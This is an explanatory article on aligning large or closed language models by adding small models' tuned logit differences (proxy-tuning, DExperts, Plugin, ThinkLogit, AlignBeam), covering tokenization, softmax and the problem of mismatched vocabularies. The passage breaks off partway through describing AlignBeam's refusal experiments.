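# Aligning closed AI models with small open models: the limits set by hidden vocabularies and missing smaller versions

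## How language models produce text, and what a closed service hides

A large language model is a neural network that predicts how a text will continue. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on such models. Developers usually change a model's behavior by training it further, which alters the billions of numbers inside it. Some newer methods leave the large model unchanged and use a small, cheaply trained model to influence its output. The strongest of them, proxy-tuning, takes the change that training made to the small model's predictions and adds it to the large model's predictions at every step of generating text.

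Using one model to align another is easy enough when anyone can download both. But many of the most capable models can't be downloaded. Companies run them on their own machines and send back little except finished text. How far a small open model can align a closed one depends on how language models produce text, and on which parts of that process the company lets outsiders see or change.

### The writing loop

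A language model reads and writes in tokens, which are pieces of text that it handles in one step each. A token is often a whole word together with the space before it, and sometimes a fragment of a word or a punctuation mark. The model's vocabulary is the fixed, numbered list of all the tokens it can use. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026) gives the vocabulary size of Meta's Llama 3 as 128,000 tokens, and notes that "learning" could be a single token but is more commonly split into "learn" and "-ing".

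The tokenizer is the program that splits text into tokens and joins tokens back into text. Its vocabulary usually comes from byte-pair encoding, in which a program starts from single characters or bytes, finds the adjacent pair that occurs most often in a large body of text, makes it a new token, and repeats this tens of thousands of times. Common words end up as one token and rare words as several, but the splits can look arbitrary. In the tokenizer of OpenAI's GPT-4o, "anyhow" in the middle of a sentence is one token, while "Anyhow" at the start of a sentence is two, "Any" and "how". Text in languages other than English tends to break into smaller pieces. In the textbook *Speech and Language Processing*, Jurafsky and Martin (2026) count 27 tokens in the twelve-word German title of a paper by Einstein.

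Different developers build different tokenizers, so the same sentence becomes a different series of numbers in GPT, Claude or DeepSeek models (Together AI, *tokens and tokenization*). Users type and receive text, and are generally unaware of the conversion at either end (Hayase, Liu and colleagues, 2026, *Sampling from Your Language Model One Byte at a Time*). The conversion matters to anyone who wants to combine two models, because token number 5,000 in one vocabulary may be unrelated to token number 5,000 in another.

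A language model predicts the next token in a text by giving every token in its vocabulary a probability. In an example from Jurafsky and Martin, the text is "So long and thanks for", and the model gives "all" a probability of 0.44 and "the" 0.33. If the program running the model picks "all", it adds that token to the end of the text and runs the model again, and "the" now gets 0.77. The program produces a whole answer by repeating this step.

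The probabilities start out as raw scores. For each token in the vocabulary the network produces a number called a logit, which can be positive or negative and has no fixed scale. A function called softmax then turns the logits into probabilities. It raises the constant *e* (about 2.718) to the power of each logit, which makes every score positive, and divides each result by the sum of all of them, which makes the total come to 1. Take a toy vocabulary of three tokens, and let the text so far be "The soup was":

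| Token | Logit | *e* to the power of the logit | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| hot | 2 | 7.39 | 0.67 |
| cold | 1 | 2.72 | 0.24 |
| salty | 0 | 1.00 | 0.09 |

The middle column adds up to 11.11, and dividing each entry by that sum gives the last column. A real model does the same calculation over its whole vocabulary, which has 128,000 entries in Llama 3.

Softmax probabilities depend only on the gaps between logits, so adding 5 to all three scores would leave the probabilities unchanged. But a modest change to a single logit can shift them considerably. Raising the score of "salty" from 0 to 2 would give "hot" and "salty" a probability of 0.42 each and lower "cold" to 0.16. An outsider who can add numbers to a model's logits can therefore change what it writes without altering anything inside it. Logarithms of the probabilities, known as log-probabilities, would work just as well as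 logits, because they are the logits minus one constant (2.41 for the original scores) and so have the same gaps. But the outsider needs them for all the tokens that matter, and a service may return only a few.

The program then chooses a token. It can always take the most probable one, which is called greedy decoding, but Jurafsky and Martin note that the resulting text is generic and often repetitive. More commonly, the program draws a token at random in proportion to the probabilities. Because there are so many improbable tokens, it occasionally picks an odd one. To make this less likely, the program often divides all the logits by a number below 1, called the temperature, which raises the probability of the likeliest tokens. With a temperature of 0.5, "hot" in the soup example rises from 0.67 to 0.87. The choice is still random, so the same question can produce a different answer each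 time. Some steering methods depend on that variety because they have a small model pick the best of several answers.

A question typed into a chat window goes through the same loop. Jurafsky and Martin use the example of a question about who wrote *The Origin of Species*. The service first puts its own standing instructions before the user's words (in their example, two sentences asking for concise and correct answers), and the tokenizer turns the combined text into 29 numbers. The network gives each token in the vocabulary a score, and "Charles" will probably get a high one. The program picks a token, adds it to the text and runs the network again, repeating this until the network produces a special token that marks the end of the answer. In this simple version, the user sees the answer only once it is complete.

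Someone who runs a model on their own computer can stop the loop at any point. They can read or change the logits before the program chooses a token, or replace a token and let the model continue. With a closed service, the loop runs on the provider's machines, and the user can do only what the provider's interface allows.

### What tuning does to a model

The numbers inside a network are its weights, and training is the process of setting them. In pretraining, the first and longest stage, a program shows the model an enormous amount of text, has it predict each token from the ones before, and adjusts the weights to make the correct token more probable. A pretrained model, also called a base model, has picked up a great deal of knowledge, but it only continues text and does not reliably do what a user asks. When OpenAI's researchers asked an early GPT model to explain the moon landing to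 a six-year-old, it responded with a similar request, to explain the theory of gravity to a six-year-old, which is a reasonable continuation of the text.

Tuning, or fine-tuning, is further training on a smaller, more selective set of examples. In instruction tuning, the examples are requests paired with good responses. In preference alignment, each example is a request with two responses, one that a judge preferred and one that the judge rejected. Training makes the preferred response more probable and the rejected one less probable. Many developers add a stage that rewards the model for correct answers that a program can check, such as solutions to mathematical problems.

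Tuning can have a very large effect. *Tuning Language Models by Proxy* (Liu, Han and colleagues, 2024) compared the 70-billion-weight version of Llama 2, an earlier Meta model, before and after Meta tuned it for conversation. The base model got 9.6% of arithmetic word problems right, and the tuned model got 51.8%. On a test that presents a list of hateful statements and checks whether the model adds to it, the base model's output was toxic 67% of the time and the tuned model's essentially never. The two versions have the same vocabulary and the same number of weights. Seen from outside, tuning changes only the logits that the model produces for a given text, so it can be imitated by changing the logits directly.

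The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines alignment as a model's propensity to use its capabilities in line with human intentions, values or norms, which may be those of developers, users, particular communities or society as a whole. Jurafsky and Martin call the concept "very underspecified", with reason, since people's values conflict and somebody has to decide whose count. Methods that steer one model with another have a narrower aim, which is to make a model's outputs follow stated preferences or safety rules, for instance by declining to write abuse or admitting that a popular belief is false. Success at this doesn't establish whether the rules are good, or what the large model would do without the steering, since its weights are unchanged.

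### Closed models, open-weight models and families

Anyone can download, run and tune the weights of an open-weight model. Outsiders can use a closed model only through its provider's service, in an app or through an application programming interface (API), which lets one program send requests to another. Some providers of closed models also return probabilities along with the text, and some will tune a model on a customer's examples without giving the customer the tuned weights.

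Models often come in families, which are sets of models that one developer has trained in a similar way at different sizes, usually with a common vocabulary. Together AI notes that the tokenizer is typically fixed within a family from pretraining onwards. Meta, for example, released Llama 2 with 7, 13 and 70 billion weights, and each size came as both a base model and a tuned chat model. Someone who wants to steer the 70-billion base model can therefore download a smaller model from the same family in two versions that differ only by tuning. Comparing the two shows what tuning changed, in the same vocabulary that the large model uses. The smaller models in a closed family are normally closed too, so the most natural pair for steering a closed model is unavailable.

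Liu and colleagues give two reasons for steering a large model with a small one instead of tuning the large one directly: tuning has become very expensive, and outsiders can't do it when the weights are private. The expense is clear from the models' sizes. At the common precision of two bytes per weight, the 70-billion model takes up about 140 gigabytes and the 7-billion model about 14. Tuning all the weights needs several times as much memory again, because AdamW, the default training algorithm according to *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback*, stores extra numbers for every weight it updates. Less expensive forms of tuning update only a small share of the weights, but they still require access to the model's internals, so outsiders can't use them on a private model.

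The case for steering a closed model also depends on closed models being better. Advanced open-weight models trail the best closed ones by only several months, according to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026). The UK's AI Security Institute put the gap in cyberattack and defence skills at four to seven months, as reported in Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026). People who are content with capabilities several months old and can pay for the hardware might do better to download and tune an open model. Steering a closed model makes more sense for people who need the newest capabilities or whose organisation already relies on a particular service.

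### What a method may need from the large model

Any method that intervenes while a model generates text needs information from whoever runs the model, at minimum its vocabulary. To add one model's scores to another's, a program must know which entries in the two lists of scores refer to the same token. A company can publish the vocabulary and keep everything else private. OpenAI, for example, released the tokenizer for GPT-4 but never its weights.

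A method may also need the probabilities of every token, or at least of the most likely few. To produce more than one token, it may need continuation from partial text, which lets the user supply the beginning of an answer and have the model go on from there. Once a small model has changed which token comes next, the large model has to predict the following token from the changed text, which is impossible if the service starts every answer afresh.

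Liu and colleagues tried proxy-tuning on GPT-3.5, a closed OpenAI model. The service returned log-probabilities for only the top five tokens at each step and did not continue partly written answers. Although they had the tokenizer and a pair of small models, they could steer only one-token answers, so they used multiple-choice questions, where the whole answer is the letter A, B, C or D.

Some methods need a smaller version of the large model, to serve as the small pair or as the starting point for one. Others update the large model's weights, so its owner, or a customer using the owner's tuning service, must train it.

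No method needs everything on this list. To produce answers of any length, proxy-tuning needs the vocabulary, the probabilities, the ability to continue from partial text, and a suitable pair of small models. Training a strong model on labels from a weak one requires updating the strong model's weights, but doesn't require its probabilities. If the small model only writes advice into the prompt or picks the best of several finished answers, the method needs only text from the large model, which even the most closed service returns.

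## Adding a small model's learned change to a large model's predictions

Proxy-tuning runs three models side by side: the large model that someone wants to steer, and a small pair, which is one small model before and after tuning. At every step all three read the same text and produce a logit for each token in their common vocabulary. A program subtracts the untuned small model's logits from the tuned one's, adds the difference to the large model's logits, and applies softmax:

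> new probabilities = softmax[ large + α × (small tuned − small untuned) ]

The strength factor α sets how much of the difference between the two small models' predictions is added to the large model's. At 0, the large model's predictions are unchanged, and at 1, the usual setting, the full difference is added. The program then picks a token, and all three models continue from it at the next step.

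Take the soup example again, and suppose that someone has tuned the small model on reviews of chilled soups. With α at 1, the calculation goes like this:

| Token | Large | Small tuned | Small untuned | Difference | Sum | Probability before | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| hot | 2 | 0.5 | 1.5 | −1 | 1 | 0.67 | 0.17 |
| cold | 1 | 2 | 0.5 | +1.5 | 2.5 | 0.24 | 0.77 |
| salty | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.09 | 0.06 |

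With α at 0.5, the probability of "cold" would be 0.51, and with α at 2 it would be 0.96. The same calculation can be done by multiplication. The tuned small model gives "cold" a probability of 0.74 and the untuned one gives it 0.23, a ratio of about 3.2. If you multiply the large model's probability for each word by that word's ratio, then divide by the total so that the results add up to 1, you get the last column again.

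The program subtracts the small untuned model's predictions because the small tuned model has a small model's errors as well as the behavior it learned from tuning. *An Emulator for Fine-Tuning Large Language Models using Small Language Models* (Mitchell, Rafailov and colleagues, 2023) illustrates this by asking where the cellist Yo-Yo Ma was born. The small tuned model answers with a place, but the wrong one. The small untuned model gives high probability to two places and also to the year of his birth, so the ratio of the tuned model's probabilities to the untuned model's favors places over years. The large untuned model gives more probability to the right city than to the wrong one, but it may answer with the year. Multiplying its probabilities by the ratio makes the year less likely and leaves the right city as the most likely answer.

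Mitchell and colleagues published the technique as emulated fine-tuning a few months before the proxy-tuning paper, but the equation is older than both. *DExperts* (Liu, Sap and colleagues, 2021) used it to make GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, less abusive. It tuned an "expert" model on inoffensive online comments and an "anti-expert" on toxic ones, then added the difference between their predictions to GPT-2's, with α set to 2. In 25 attempts at continuing each harmless opening line, GPT-2 alone produced something toxic at least once for 52% of the lines. Steering reduced this to about 12%, whether the two tuned models were as large as the steered model or much smaller. Human raters found the steered text as fluent as the original. Tuning on about 650 toxic comments, which took three minutes on one graphics chip, was enough to match the strongest rival method. The technique also worked on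 a small GPT-3 model that OpenAI offered only through its API, which at the time returned log-probabilities for the top 100 tokens.

Proxy-tuning replaces the anti-expert with an ordinary untuned model, so nobody has to collect examples of bad behavior. Any tuned model can serve as the expert if its untuned version is also available.

### Why the difference acts as a reward

The equation also follows from a standard account of preference tuning, and Mitchell and colleagues derive it that way. Fix one request, and let *y* stand for any complete answer to it. The untuned model gives *y* a probability U(*y*), and the tuned model gives it T(*y*). A reward r(*y*) scores how good the answer is. Tuning then looks for the T that makes this quantity as large as possible:

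> average reward − β × KL(T, U)

The second term is a penalty, the Kullback–Leibler divergence KL(T, U), which is the average of log(T(*y*)/U(*y*)) over answers *y* drawn from the tuned model. It is zero if tuning has changed nothing, and it grows as the two models' predictions become more different. Without the penalty, training could produce a model that gives the same high-scoring answer every time. The constant β sets the strength of the penalty.

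The best possible T is:

> T(*y*) = U(*y*) × exp(r(*y*)/β) / Z

Here Z is the sum of U(*y*) × exp(r(*y*)/β) over all possible answers, which makes the probabilities add up to 1. We can check the solution by writing T\*(*y*) for the right-hand side. The original quantity then equals β × log Z − β × KL(T, T\*). A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are identical, so the quantity is largest when T = T\*.

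Taking logarithms and rearranging gives the reward:

> r(*y*) = β × log(T(*y*)/U(*y*)) + β × log Z

The last term is the same for every answer to the request, so it doesn't affect which answer scores higher. Anyone who has both versions of a model can therefore recover the reward behind the tuning, up to a constant, by comparing the two versions' probabilities. In the soup example, the log-ratio is 1.16 for "cold" and −1.34 for "hot". Mitchell and colleagues point out that this works for any tuned model, even one that learned from example answers without an explicit reward, because every tuned model is the best solution for some reward.

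If L(*y*) is the large model's probability for an answer *y*, tuning that model with the same reward and β would give L(*y*) × T(*y*)/U(*y*), divided by a new Z. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication and division into addition and subtraction, which gives the proxy-tuning equation with α at 1. Other values of α correspond to other penalties. Setting α to 2, for instance, imitates tuning the large model with half the β.

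This derivation assumes that the small pair's reward is also right for the large model, which is doubtful in some cases. For example, tuning might teach a small model to decline questions it usually gets wrong. The log-ratio would then favor declining, even when the large model would have answered correctly. A small model may also learn only a crude version of what a large model would learn from the same examples.

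The program also makes an approximation. It can't compute Z, which would require summing over every possible answer, so it makes the probabilities add up to 1 at each token instead. This can change the results considerably. Suppose the large model opens half its replies with "Well" and half with "Frankly", and follows "Frankly" with an insult 90% of the time, so it insults the user in 45% of replies. The untuned small model follows "Frankly" with an insult 50% of the time and the tuned one 10% of the time, and their probabilities are the same everywhere else. The ratio of tuned to untuned probability is 0.2 for an insult and 1.8 for a polite remark. Applying these ratios to complete replies cuts insults to 13%, partly by making "Frankly" a less likely opening. Applying them token by token cuts insults only to 25%, because both small models give "Frankly" the same probability as an opening,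 so the large model still uses it half the time.

The two calculations agree for the small pair, so the error comes entirely from the large model continuing its sentences differently from the small one. Methods that use the same log-ratio to choose among longer pieces of text can account for some of what the token-by-token version misses, and a later section covers them.

### What the Llama 2 experiments found

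The main test of proxy-tuning dates from early 2024, and its models are now several generations old. Liu and colleagues took the 7-billion-weight Llama 2 in its untuned and chat versions and used the pair to steer the untuned 13-billion and 70-billion models. Meta's own chat versions of the two larger models show what direct tuning achieves. The results for the 70-billion model, in percent, were:

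| Test | Untuned | Steered | Directly tuned | Small tuned model alone | Share of gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open-ended instructions, win rate | 3.7 | 88.0 | 90.4 | 82.5 | 97 |
| Grade-school mathematics, correct | 9.6 | 32.0 | 51.8 | 23.0 | 53 |
| Hateful prompts, toxic output | 67.4 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 100 |
| Misleading questions, multiple choice | 42.3 | 59.2 | 68.3 | 55.9 | 65 |
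| Misleading questions, true and informative answers | 53.9 | 85.1 | 79.6 | 81.3 | 121 |

Liu and colleagues report that steering closed an average of 88% of the gap between the untuned and tuned models. The share varied widely by task, from nearly all of the gap in following instructions and refusing to write abuse to only about half in mathematics.

By the same measure that gave 88%, the small 7-billion-parameter chat model would close about 76% of the gap on its own. Most of what tuning adds on these tests is therefore behavior that a small model can also learn. The large model adds the difference between the second and fourth columns, which is nine points in mathematics, three to six on the instructions and the misleading questions, and nothing on toxicity.

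When answering misleading questions in its own words, the steered model gave true answers 92% of the time, against 86% for Meta's chat model, which was tuned directly. The steered model was only one point less informative. Liu and colleagues suggest that tuning a model's weights can damage some of its knowledge, which steering preserves.

Steering the 13-billion-parameter model changed some tokens more than others. In the mathematics answers, it raised the probability of the chosen token by 0.13 on average on the left side of an equation, where the model sets up the calculation, and by 0.06 on the right side, where it only states the result. On the misleading questions, the tokens that gained most belonged to phrases such as "There is no scientific", "is a common myth" and "I cannot provide". So the small pair mainly supplied a way of approaching the question, and the facts came from the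 large model.

Mitchell and colleagues reached a similar conclusion in a different experiment, combining small and large models from the Llama 1, Llama 2 and Falcon families. Steering a large untuned model with a small pair closed nearly 70% of the gap in factual accuracy between a large tuned model and a small one. Steering a small untuned model with a large pair mostly improved helpfulness instead. This suggests that a small pair limits how helpful the steered model can become, however large that model is. GPT-4 scored the answers. It agreed with human annotators only 61% of the time on whether an answer contained a factual error, but when the researchers checked a sample of the disagreements, they found that GPT-4 was usually right.

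The method worked less well for programming. Liu and colleagues used CodeLlama-7B-Python, a Llama 2 model that Meta had trained further on code, as the small tuned model. On a test of writing Python functions, steering raised the share of problems that the untuned 13-billion-parameter model solved within ten attempts from 33.7% to 65.7%. But the small code model solved 68.9% by itself, so using it without the large model would have been better. The steered 70-billion-parameter model solved 70.7%, barely more than the small model and far less than the 89.2% solved by the directly tuned version. On a second programming test, both steered models did worse than the small one.

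Rearranging the equation helps to explain this. With α at 1, it is the same as starting from the small tuned model and adding the difference between the large and small untuned models:

> small tuned + (large − small untuned)

Proxy-tuning can be seen as giving a small specialized model the benefit of a larger model's general training. Liu and colleagues suspect that this benefit was small in the code experiment because the small model had already had so much training on code. The method should therefore help most where the large model has knowledge that the small one lacks and tuning is needed only to bring it out.

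### Strength, mixtures and unlikely tokens

The steering happens while the model generates text, so a user can adjust it without retraining. Liu and colleagues varied its strength, α, between 0.2 and 2 on the misleading questions. The share of true answers rose steadily with α, but the share of informative ones peaked at 0.4, probably because stronger steering led the model to decline more questions. Declining avoids false statements, so a rise in truthfulness alone is weak evidence of a better model.

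Users can also combine several small models. Mitchell and colleagues tuned one 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model to be helpful and another to be harmless, then added a weighted mixture of the two models' differences from the untuned version. Changing the weights moved the output smoothly between the two aims. Applying the same mixtures to the 70-billion-parameter model made its output more helpful for the same amount of harm. A user could therefore set the balance differently for a children's tutor and a security researcher with the same three small models.

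Steering can make the large model produce text that it would otherwise almost never write. Liu and colleagues also tuned the 7-billion-parameter model on mathematics solutions that give the final answer after four hash signs, "####". The large models had not had this training, but when steered they used the format in more than 99.7% of their answers. The steered 70-billion-parameter model solved 53.9% of the problems, compared with 32.0% when steered with the chat model, which suggests that a pair tuned for the task is much better than a general one.

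Promoting unlikely tokens is useful for enforcing a format or a refusal, but it can also do damage. A small model's probability estimates for very unlikely tokens are unreliable, yet the ratio between them can be large. If the untuned model gives a token one chance in a million and the tuned model gives it one in ten thousand, the ratio is 100. Mitchell and colleagues warn that such ratios can give poor tokens a high probability. They tried ignoring the large model's influence on tokens outside the small tuned model's most likely candidates. A light version reduced factual errors slightly, from 0.300 to 0.289 per answer, but stricter versions increased them to about 0.35.

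The earlier *DExperts* (Liu et al.) used a different safeguard. Before adding the difference, it discarded every token to which the large model gave a low probability. This keeps the text fluent, but it would also rule out a format like "####" wherever the large model gave it too little probability. A closed service that returns only its top few tokens imposes the same restriction on all its users.

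### Training one small model to correct the large one

A small pair records how tuning changed a small model, and nobody consults the large model while making it. Hiranandani, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Logits are All We Need to Adapt Closed Models*, train the small model together with the large one instead. Their method, Plugin, replaces the pair with a single reweighting model. At each step it multiplies the large model's probability for every token by the reweighting model's probability for the same token, and divides by the total:

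> new probability = large × reweighting / (sum of the products over the vocabulary)

In logarithms this is again an addition. The reweighting model takes the place of the ratio between the tuned and untuned small models.

To train the reweighting model, a program runs both models on examples of the desired text and combines their probabilities. It then adjusts the reweighting model so that the combination gives more probability to the token that actually comes next, while the large model's weights stay fixed. Because training measures the combined result, the reweighting model learns to fix this particular large model's mistakes and can leave its correct predictions alone. This removes the need to assume that a change learned by a small model suits the large one, but it requires the large model's probabilities during training as well as afterwards.

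Hiranandani and colleagues justify the method by treating the large model as a classifier trained on partly mislabeled data, with the user's examples as the correct labels. A full correction would need a number for every pair of tokens, or 10 billion numbers for a vocabulary of 100,000, so they use one number per token, which the reweighting model recalculates at every step.

The experiments used three open models in place of closed ones, because the commercial services did not provide the logits. These were GPT-2 Medium, GPT-2 XL and Llama 3.1 with 8 billion weights. The tasks were to turn structured data into sentences (two datasets), write a sentence containing given words, and write product descriptions in the style of Adidas. One measure was BLEU, which compares the word sequences in a text with those in a reference text and runs from 0 to 1.

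Plugin's clearest success was on the task with given words, where it scored 0.27. Llama 3.1 alone scored 0.06, and a small model trained on the same examples scored 0.08. Averaging the two models' probabilities gave only 0.18, so the method of combining them mattered. On one of the data-to-text tasks, Plugin improved only slightly on putting three examples in the prompt, from 0.35 to 0.37. For the Adidas descriptions, the difference between Plugin (0.061) and the small model (0.051) was within the variation between training runs. When the large model was weak, including it lowered the score. With GPT-2 Medium on that same data-to-text task, Plugin scored 0.19, while a new small model alone scored 0.24.

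These results support the claim that probabilities alone can teach a model a style. They are weak evidence for alignment, because a model can match the wording of a reference text without reliably following a rule, and the largest stand-in for a commercial model was far smaller than a real one. Hiranandani and colleagues use the results to argue that providers should release logits along with the text.

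### Transferring long reasoning

Since 2025, researchers have applied the equation to reasoning models, which write out long solutions before answering and often stop to check a step or try another approach. Developers usually produce this behavior with reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers. This training is expensive for a large model and much cheaper for a small one.

Ouyang, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *RAST*, first measured how much reinforcement learning changes a model's predictions. They took 50 solutions by a 32-billion-parameter model trained this way and fed them token by token to the same model without that training. Its first choice matched the next token in the solution more than 95% of the time. Many of the exceptions were words that start a check, a correction or a new approach. If training mainly changes how often a model does these things, a small model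 might learn the change nearly as well as a large one.

They then steered the untuned 32-billion-parameter model from Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 family with pairs of smaller models in three sizes. On MATH500, a set of competition-style problems, the large model scored 68.6% alone and 81.3% after direct training. With steering, it scored 73.7% using a 1.5-billion pair, 79.0% using a 7-billion pair and 80.7% using a 14-billion pair. The smallest pair was at a disadvantage because it had been trained with a different prompt format. The best steered result came from a pair whose models were each nearly half the size of the large one.

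The method worked less well on harder problems. On the 2024 AIME, an American competition for strong school students, even the 14-billion pair raised the score only from 3.3% to 18.3%, while direct training reached 27.6%. The method also worked less well when the models were further apart in size. On MATH500, the 7-billion pair recovered 94% of the benefit of direct training in a 14-billion model, but 82% in the 32-billion one. Ouyang and colleagues conclude that too large a gap in capability may hinder the transfer, which is discouraging for anyone hoping to steer a frontier model with a model small enough to run on a laptop.

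Zhang, Khalifa and colleagues (2025), in *Logit Arithmetic Elicits Long Reasoning Capabilities Without Training*, tested a wider gap. Their method, ThinkLogit, steers the same 32-billion Qwen model with a reasoning model of 1.5 billion weights, about a twentieth of its size. The Chinese company DeepSeek had made the small model by training a Qwen model on long solutions from its own large reasoning model, R1. It had also trained the 32-billion Qwen model in the same way, which provides a comparison. The scores below are averages over eight attempts, in percent:

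| Test | Small reasoning model | Large model | Large model, steered | Large model, directly tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (mathematics) | 16.2 | 14.6 | 22.5 | 45.8 |
| AIME 2025 (mathematics) | 18.8 | 8.3 | 19.2 | 35.0 |
| AMC 2023 (mathematics) | 51.2 | 57.2 | 62.2 | 76.9 |
| MATH, hardest level | 47.5 | 44.7 | 55.3 | 72.7 |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 28.9 | 36.9 | 41.8 | 55.6 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 36.2 | 48.3 | 54.1 | 75.4 |

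The steered model beat both of its components on every test, though only narrowly on AIME 2025. Its average score rose from 35.0 to 42.5, a relative improvement of 21.5%. This gain closed 30% of the gap to DeepSeek's directly tuned model, which was trained on 800,000 examples, and 45% of the gap to another tuned version trained on only 1,000. Both shares are well below the 88% for Llama 2, which fits the pattern in the earlier experiments. A small model's learned change can transfer manners and habits almost completely, but it transfers much less of a skill that the small model has only partly acquired.

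A better small model helps a great deal. Replacing the 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model with a 7-billion-parameter one raised the AIME 2024 score from 22.5 to 35.8. Zhang and colleagues also trained the small model on problems where it and the large model disagreed, to improve it further. The preferred solution was the large model's correct one in some training pairs and the small model's in others. Like Plugin, this fits the small model to the large one, but it needs only finished answers from the large model during training. The average rose further, to 43.5, but all the training pairs were mathematics problems, and the programming score fell from 54.1 to 52.4.

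Methods that use less compute did not achieve the same effect. Putting one long worked solution in the prompt made the large model write more and score lower. Forcing it to continue by adding "Wait" whenever it was about to stop often led it to repeat the same conclusion.

ThinkLogit also has problems with repetition. In an earlier version of the paper, Zhang and colleagues found that steering from the first token produced repetitive text and the lowest accuracy of any setting they tried, and that leaving the first 100 tokens unsteered worked best. The later version describes a failure on a problem about a game with a stack of tokens. The steered model correctly worked out that a stack of 21 was a winning position, then listed it among the losing ones. This error broke the pattern it needed, and it went back to checking positions one at a time until it ran out of space. In another failure,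 on a geometry problem, it derived the same conditions repeatedly for more than 1,000 tokens and then guessed. In both cases, steering made the large model go back over its work but didn't give it the insight it needed to benefit from doing so.

Running three models takes more computing than running one. Steering slowed the 32-billion-parameter model from 10.1 to 7.6 tokens per second, mostly because the program ran the models one after another when it could have run them in parallel. Mitchell and colleagues had earlier sped up steering by having the small tuned model draft several tokens, which the other two models then checked in a single pass. This works because the steered model would usually have chosen the same tokens. It made a steered 70-billion-parameter model almost 2.5 times faster without changing its output.

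Most of these experiments steered an untuned large model, but the models that companies sell have already been tuned extensively. Adding the difference between an ordinary chat model and its untuned version would largely repeat a change the company has already made. A more suitable pair of small models would differ only in the new behavior. Zhang and colleagues tried something close to this on DeepSeek's tuned 32-billion-parameter model, which already reasons at length. They used the 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model and a version of it with additional reinforcement learning. The large model's score rose from 45.8 to 47.5 on AIME 2024 and from 35.0 to 37.9 on AIME 2025. Each test has 30 problems, so the gain was less than one problem on either.

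## Why the two models must share a vocabulary, and ways to connect different ones

Proxy-tuning works only if all the models have the same vocabulary, and most of the experiments described so far used models from a single family. Someone who wants to steer a closed model will often have to use another developer's small models, which have a different vocabulary. Researchers have found several ways to connect models with different vocabularies, but each requires something from the large model that a closed service may not provide.

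### Why the scores do not line up

Suppose entry 500 is " soup" in the large model's vocabulary and "ing" in the small pair's. If tuning raised the small model's score for "ing" by 2, adding the lists would raise the large model's score for " soup" by 2, making it more likely to write " soup" where the small model had learned to write "ing". Vocabularies can also differ in size. Pythia, a family of open research models, has a vocabulary of about 50,300 tokens, and Google's open Gemma models have one of 256,000, so a small Pythia pair would have no scores to add to most of a large Gemma model's entries.

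An obvious fix is to match entries by their text and ignore their numbers. This works better the more the vocabularies overlap. *TokAlign++* (Li, Deng and colleagues, 2026) compared Pythia's vocabulary with four others and found overlaps of 6% with Gemma, 27% with Qwen 2, 28% with Llama 2 and 33% with Llama 3. The Gemma figure is probably too low, because tokenizers mark the space before a word in different ways. The paper treats " legend" as a token that Gemma has and Pythia lacks, although Pythia has the same word with a different space marker.

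Some vocabularies overlap much more. Goddard and Fernandes Neto (2025), in *Training-Free Tokenizer Transplantation via Orthogonal Matching Pursuit*, counted about 110,000 tokens shared by Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3, or 86% of Llama 3's vocabulary. Such overlaps exist partly because developers borrow from each other. For example, Llama 3's tokenizer appears to extend one that OpenAI published, according to Hayase and colleagues.

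Even a large overlap between vocabularies doesn't solve the problem, because tokenizers also split text in different places. *TokSuite* (Altıntaş, Ehghaghi et al., 2026) compared 14 tokenizers by training 14 models that were otherwise alike. It describes how GPT-4's tokenizer splits "1337" into "133" and "7", while others make every digit a separate token. GPT-2's tokenizer splits "we'll" into "we" and "'ll", while the tokenizer of BLOOM, an open multilingual model, can keep it whole.

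These differences affect what a probability means. *Cross-Tokenizer Likelihood Scoring Algorithms for Language Model Distillation* (Phan, Khisti and Ullrich, 2025) gives the example of the prompt "111+11=12", where the next digit should be 2. Llama 3's tokenizer writes 122 as one token, so the token "12" was never followed by "2" in its training text, and the model won't produce "2" here. A small model that writes digits one at a time would give "2" a high probability. Both vocabularies contain "2", but Llama 3's low score for it comes from tokenization, not arithmetic, so adding the two models' scores would mix a sensible prediction with a meaningless one.

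The same thing happens with ordinary words. Hayase and colleagues gave OLMo2-1B, a small open model, the text "Hello wor", which its tokenizer splits into "Hello" and " wor". A reader would expect "ld" to come next, but the model gave it a probability of about 0.0005. When the text was only "Hello", the model gave the single token " world" a probability of 0.03, 60 times as high. In the model's training text, " world" was always one token, so the model learned that "ld" doesn't follow " wor".

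The effect is large wherever text breaks off inside a word. Hayase and colleagues cut 100,000 English documents at random points and had the same model predict the next character. It was right 29% of the time when the text was tokenized as it stood, and 82% of the time with a correction for the boundary. In another test, a small Qwen 3 model successfully finished 57% of computer programs cut off at a random place without the correction, and 82% with it. A steering program that lets a small model write " wor" and then has the large model continue would have the same problem.

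### Translating the small model's tokens through text

One way to connect two vocabularies is to use the text itself as a go-between. Chawla, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) do this in a method called AlignBeam, which uses a small, safety-tuned model to make another model refuse harmful requests. At each step, the program takes the small model's 50 most likely tokens and turns each one back into text. It then splits that text with the large model's tokenizer. If the result is a single token, the program knows which entry in the large model's list corresponds to it, and it averages the two probabilities:

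> blended score = α × small model's probability + (1 − α) × large model's probability

Here α is usually 0.5. If the small model gives "Sorry" a probability of 0.6 and "Sure" 0.01, while the large model gives them 0.02 and 0.5, then "Sorry" gets a blended score of 0.31 and "Sure" gets 0.255, so the answer will probably start with "Sorry". Finally, the program rescales the scores to add up to 1.

When the two models came from different families, about 12% of the small model's tokens had no single-token equivalent in the large model's vocabulary. By default, the program drops these tokens. It can instead keep the first piece of each, which raised refusals of harmful requests from 81% to 94% for one model in the experiments.

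AlignBeam blends only the first few tokens of an answer, usually six, because a model that starts by refusing tends to keep refusing. The program starts three answers, one from each of the three highest-scoring tokens, and extends each with blended tokens. The large model then finishes all three by itself. A small model rates how harmful each answer is, and the program returns the safest.

Chawla and colleagues steered five models of 7 or 8 billion weights, all with one 3-billion-weight Qwen 2.5 model. Four had a different vocabulary from the small model. The fifth, Qwen 3, shared its vocabulary and served as a comparison. The table gives the percentage of harmful requests that each model refused. The AdvBench requests are direct, while those in WildJailbreak come with several sentences of misleading context.

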